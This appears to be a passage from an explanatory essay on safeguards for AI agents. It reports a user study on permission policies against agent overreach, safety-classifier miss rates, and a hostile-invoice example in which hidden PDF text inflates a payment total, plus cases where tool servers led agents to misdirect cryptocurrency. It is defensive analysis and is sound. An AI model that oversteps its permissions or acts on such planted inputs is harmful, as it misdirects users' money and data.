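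Letting people write their own rules in advance may not help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

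The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while those who judged every action blocked 60%. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The study was small, and Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment, so the exact difference is uncertain. But the result gives little reason to expect ordinary users to write strict policies.

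In Anthropic's auto mode, a model does most of the checking. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and it ignores rules so broad that they would allow any code to run. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and outside tests have been less favorable. Tu and Tu cite one in which the classifier missed up to 81% of the actions it should have stopped. A model is probably better than a person tired from approving a hundred prompts, but its decisions are less predictable than those of a fixed rule.

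### A hostile invoice

Suppose the invoice folder contains three invoices, for 400, 250 and 350, so the script should send a total of 1,000. The supplier who is owed 350 adds a line of invisible text near the top of the PDF: "Amount due: 9350.00". A person opening the file sees 350, but `find_amount` finds the hidden number first. The script emails this message to the accounts department:

```
Total: 10000.00
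```

The permissions allowed everything the script did. It listed the right folder, read only invoices and sent a correctly formatted total to the right address. The attacker did not have to deceive the agent, since the script did what the agent had written it to do.

Stack inspection also did not track values that untrusted code returned. Here, the check on `send_email` receives a number but not the invoice that inflated it.

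The experiments contain similar cases. In the rent task, Progent allowed the correct payment of 1,200, but it also allowed payments of zero and 0.01. AgentBound's container blocked a fake Google Maps server from contacting an unapproved address. But it could not stop another server from getting the agent to send cryptocurrency to the wrong recipient, because the transfer used a connection that the policy allowed.

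Information-flow designs such as CaMeL are meant to close this gap by tracking where each value came from, but in the rent task CaMeL refused the correct payment as well. Tracking would not catch the false amount in the invoices, because the total is supposed to depend on what the suppliers wrote. Someone would have to compare each invoice with a record that the supplier cannot change, such as the original purchase order.
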